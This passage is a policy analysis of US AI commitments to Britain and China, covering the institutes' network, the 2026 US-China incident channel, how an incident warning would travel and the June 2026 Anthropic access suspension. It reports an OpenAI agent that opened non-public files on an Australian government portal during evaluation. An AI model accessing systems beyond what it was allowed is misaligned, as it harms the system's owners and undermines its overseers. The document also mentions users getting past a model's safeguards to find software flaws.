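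| AI dialogue and incident channel with China, September 2026 | Political commitment | Talks under way; no public rules for the channel by mid-November 2026 |

### Britain and the network of institutes

In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum between their countries' AI safety institutes. The institutes would develop common tests, share information about the capabilities and risks of models, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, and look into exchanging staff. The memorandum's weak legal form did little harm, because each institute could do the work with its own staff and budget. By the end of the year, the institutes had jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

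The international network began in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which was the first chair. They agreed to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, but did not commit to warning each other about incidents. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, and the United States, which had launched the network, remained a member.

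Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear power and quantum computing, and the AI part includes a partnership between CAISI and the British institute. The two governments made the technology deal conditional on progress in a separate trade deal. That December, US officials suspended the technology deal because they were unhappy with Britain's position on trade, including its digital services tax and food standards.

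The suspension probably did little damage to model testing, since the British institute gets its access from American developers and was still testing their models in July 2026. It is more worrying as a precedent, because no election had taken place and the dispute had nothing to do with AI safety. A partner that accepts an AI promise as part of a trade package risks losing it if the trade talks go badly, as well as if the AI policy changes.

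### The first dialogue with China

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an AI dialogue between their governments, according to a research centre at Fudan University. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Geneva channel did not survive the change of president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and neither had technical expertise on frontier models or authority over them. CAISI's survival offers some support for this explanation, since it had its own experts and did useful work. But Trump also replaced the officials who had run the talks and had little reason to continue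 a Biden initiative, so better staffing might not have saved the channel.

The Geneva dialogue is the closest precedent for the present one. Both began with an agreement between two presidents and lacked a permanent office with authority over AI developers.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Washington issued no parallel statement at the time, according to Asia Society.

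In September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The White House then announced a dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" in a fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington. The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and neither does China's statement (CCTV News, *中美达成八点成果共识*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

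The two statements are otherwise very similar. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Washington expected the next exchange "by November" and Beijing expected it in November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

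China's commerce ministry said the dialogue comes under the trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue two senior sponsors with a regular reason to meet, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes, as happened with the British deal. The current US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

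American officials have also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent described the plan more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The promise to exchange practices is easier to keep than the promise to warn, because officials can describe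 how they test models without disclosing the results or needing any company's help.

The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the work had begun at Trump's direction (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A later president could therefore end it the same way, without having to revoke an order.

A week after the speech, it was still unclear who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also notes that China's public summary did not list the testing practices Bessent wanted to discuss.

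Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They announced no major breakthrough, but the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for stronger coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control.

The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but in the same interview he also spoke more narrowly of "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The broader version would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Xi's published remarks were more general, so the two governments may not describe the commitment in the same way. Bessent did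 not mention the incident channel in the remarks AsiaOne quoted.

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He presumably meant this as reassurance, but he has two years left in office, and a channel for preventing AI accidents may be needed for much longer.

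### How a warning would reach another government

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal during internal training and evaluation. The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August, and the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

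The US government had no known role in this warning, and it had no duty to find out about the incident or to tell the Australian government. Australia is a close US ally and a founding member of the institutes' network, but neither relationship produced a prompt warning.

A warning that travels through Washington has to pass four steps.

No federal law requires a developer to monitor its agents for incidents abroad. Companies have promised internal monitoring under the White House Accord, and federal agencies have published voluntary practices for out-of-control agents. A new president could drop both but could not repeal California's SB 53, which gives companies a legal reason to watch for certain incidents. That law is aimed mainly at death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably would not cover the Australian incident.

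This step caused most of the delay in the Australian case. If OpenAI found out on 1 August, 44 of the 84 days had already passed, and if it found out on 31 August, 74 had. A perfect hotline between Washington and Canberra would not have helped during that time, because nobody had anything to report.

**The developer tells Washington.** No statute generally requires this. CAISI's agreements and the Accord's meetings make reporting easier, but a president could end the government's participation in both, and a company can choose not to report even while they continue. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the incidents it covers within 15 days, or sooner if the danger is imminent, but those reports go to the state rather than the federal government. A federal reporting law would help most at this step.

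**The US government decides whether to tell other states about an AI incident.** No American law requires officials to warn China, or even Britain, and they may have legal reasons not to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, and intelligence about an incident may be classified. The president can declassify intelligence and order officials to send a warning. He can also privately order them to stop sending warnings, and a foreign government might never find out.

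It is also unclear which officials would decide whether to send an alert. Asia Society finds that the American agencies with authority over frontier models lack the technical knowledge that other agencies have. China has a similar problem. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his department has a small staff for this work and has not traditionally handled AI. An alert could therefore be late even if every official wanted to send it.

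The September announcement is the only public basis for expecting Washington to tell China about an AI incident. A new president could abandon the channel at once, or keep it open and never use it. Britain and Australia have other ways of hearing from Washington, including close intelligence ties, but these are not promises about AI incidents.

| Step | What obliges the actor | Could a new president remove it? |
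|---|---|---|
| The developer notices | State law for a few severe incidents; otherwise voluntary practices | Not the state law; yes for the federal practices |
| The developer tells Washington | No general federal duty | Little to remove, though he could end the agreements that encourage reports |
| Washington decides | No law; only the president's policy | Yes, without telling anyone |
| The other government hears | A political commitment to China; established contacts with allies | Yes for the channel; allies' other contacts would be harder to end |

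Some made-up numbers illustrate how the steps combine. Suppose a developer notices 70% of serious incidents in time and tells Washington about 80% of those, and officials decide to pass on 60% of what they are told. If the channel then works 90% of the time, the other government gets a prompt warning of about 30% of incidents (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). A law that made every developer report what it noticed would raise this to about 38%. A new president who cut the share that officials pass on to 20% would lower it from 30% to 10%.

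A company can also warn the affected government directly, which removes two of the four steps and most of the next president's influence over the outcome. OpenAI could reasonably contact the Australian government about an Australian website. But an American company whose agent had entered a Chinese power company's network would probably go to the US government first, because its lawyers would worry about admitting a crime and about export controls on any technical details. The government channel therefore matters most for China, which has the least reason to trust it.

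American officials have sometimes warned adversaries of danger without any agreement requiring them to. In early 2024 they warned Iran and Russia of planned terrorist attacks, following a 2015 intelligence directive. The directive covers plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people, so it would not cover most AI accidents. The two cases show that a standing instruction can produce warnings even when relations are very bad, although both attacks still went ahead.

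### The June 2026 access suspension

Foreign users experienced American unpredictability directly on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order, which a US official confirmed, was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

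The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available. Fable 5 had been on the market for less than a week.

Officials were apparently worried that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5 and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that the company had called two days earlier for the government to have power to block dangerous models. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos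 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026). Access returned after the company strengthened its security.

The decision to block foreign access reversed the policy that foreign governments had been hearing about, although it broke no promise, since Washington had not guaranteed foreigners access to any model. In July 2025, Trump had ordered officials to promote exports of American AI to allies. Ten days before the suspension, he had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licence for new models. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) also treats the decision as a reversal.

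The order made no public distinction between allies and rivals, so a British bank had no more right to the model than a Chinese one. It also had stronger legal backing than any promise to share. Congress has given the executive branch broad authority over exports, which a future president can use in the same way. A partner that builds its cyber defences around an American model would be wise to keep an alternative.

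The suspension casts less doubt on a promise of warnings. It shows that Washington can act within days when it believes a model is dangerous. A foreign government worried about cyberattacks might welcome that, since its own security benefits if fewer criminals can use the model. But the same officials gave the company concerned little explanation, so a foreign government could hardly count on a full one.

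### How other countries judge American reliability

China's foreign ministry called its AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI governance while arguing for a central United Nations role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xi said in Shenzhen that the relationship now depended on carrying out what the leaders had agreed.

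Chinese scholars were similarly hopeful and wary. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that the Republican losses in the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization wanted the United States to take concrete steps to address new frictions, after the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the summit. Both spoke to the state-run Global Times for *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), so they were unlikely to stray far from the official line.

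Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" and expected Beijing to work with the friendlier parts of his team, according to The Straits Times. Her view suggests that Trump's successor may offer China less, which would give Beijing a reason to accept a promise that might not outlast Trump.

After Washington suspended the technology deal, the British government said the relationship remained strong and it was committed to making the deal work. A government that is still negotiating has every reason to say this, so the statement is weak evidence of what British officials believe. Britain has kept its own testing institute and its own arrangements with American developers, which is slightly better evidence. If Washington stopped cooperating, Britain would lose some information but could still examine models.

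Other countries have also thought about reducing their dependence. France and Germany held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, months before the Anthropic order. Asia Society thinks the order may push governments and companies to reduce their dependence further, including by moving towards Chinese open models that Washington cannot switch off. But CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than American ones.

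Most of these assessments concern trade, access to technology or the general relationship, so they are little evidence of whether officials would pass on a warning. A government could reasonably distrust Washington on chip exports and still expect it to give warning if an American AI agent were loose in that government's hospital network, because silence would risk a crisis that neither side wanted.

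### Whether a modest channel needs legal backing

Many supporters of the channel would not mind its weak legal form. Researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline a step in the right direction. He argues that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a grand bargain or arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A small channel may therefore be the only option available. Chan has suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

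There is a good case for setting up a crisis hotline by memorandum rather than by treaty. Washington and Moscow set up theirs with a simple memorandum in 1963, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. A treaty would take years to negotiate and would probably not make a president more willing to use the hotline.

The two governments can open a modest channel with little legal backing. They can decide who staffs it, define an incident and hold regular test calls without Congress. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stresses the need for a habit of talking, which legislation cannot create. But the channel may carry little information until a domestic law requires private companies to report it.

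The other state's conduct also limits what American law could achieve. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks over the House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Regular communication under that memorandum would be some evidence that Beijing would also answer a call about AI.
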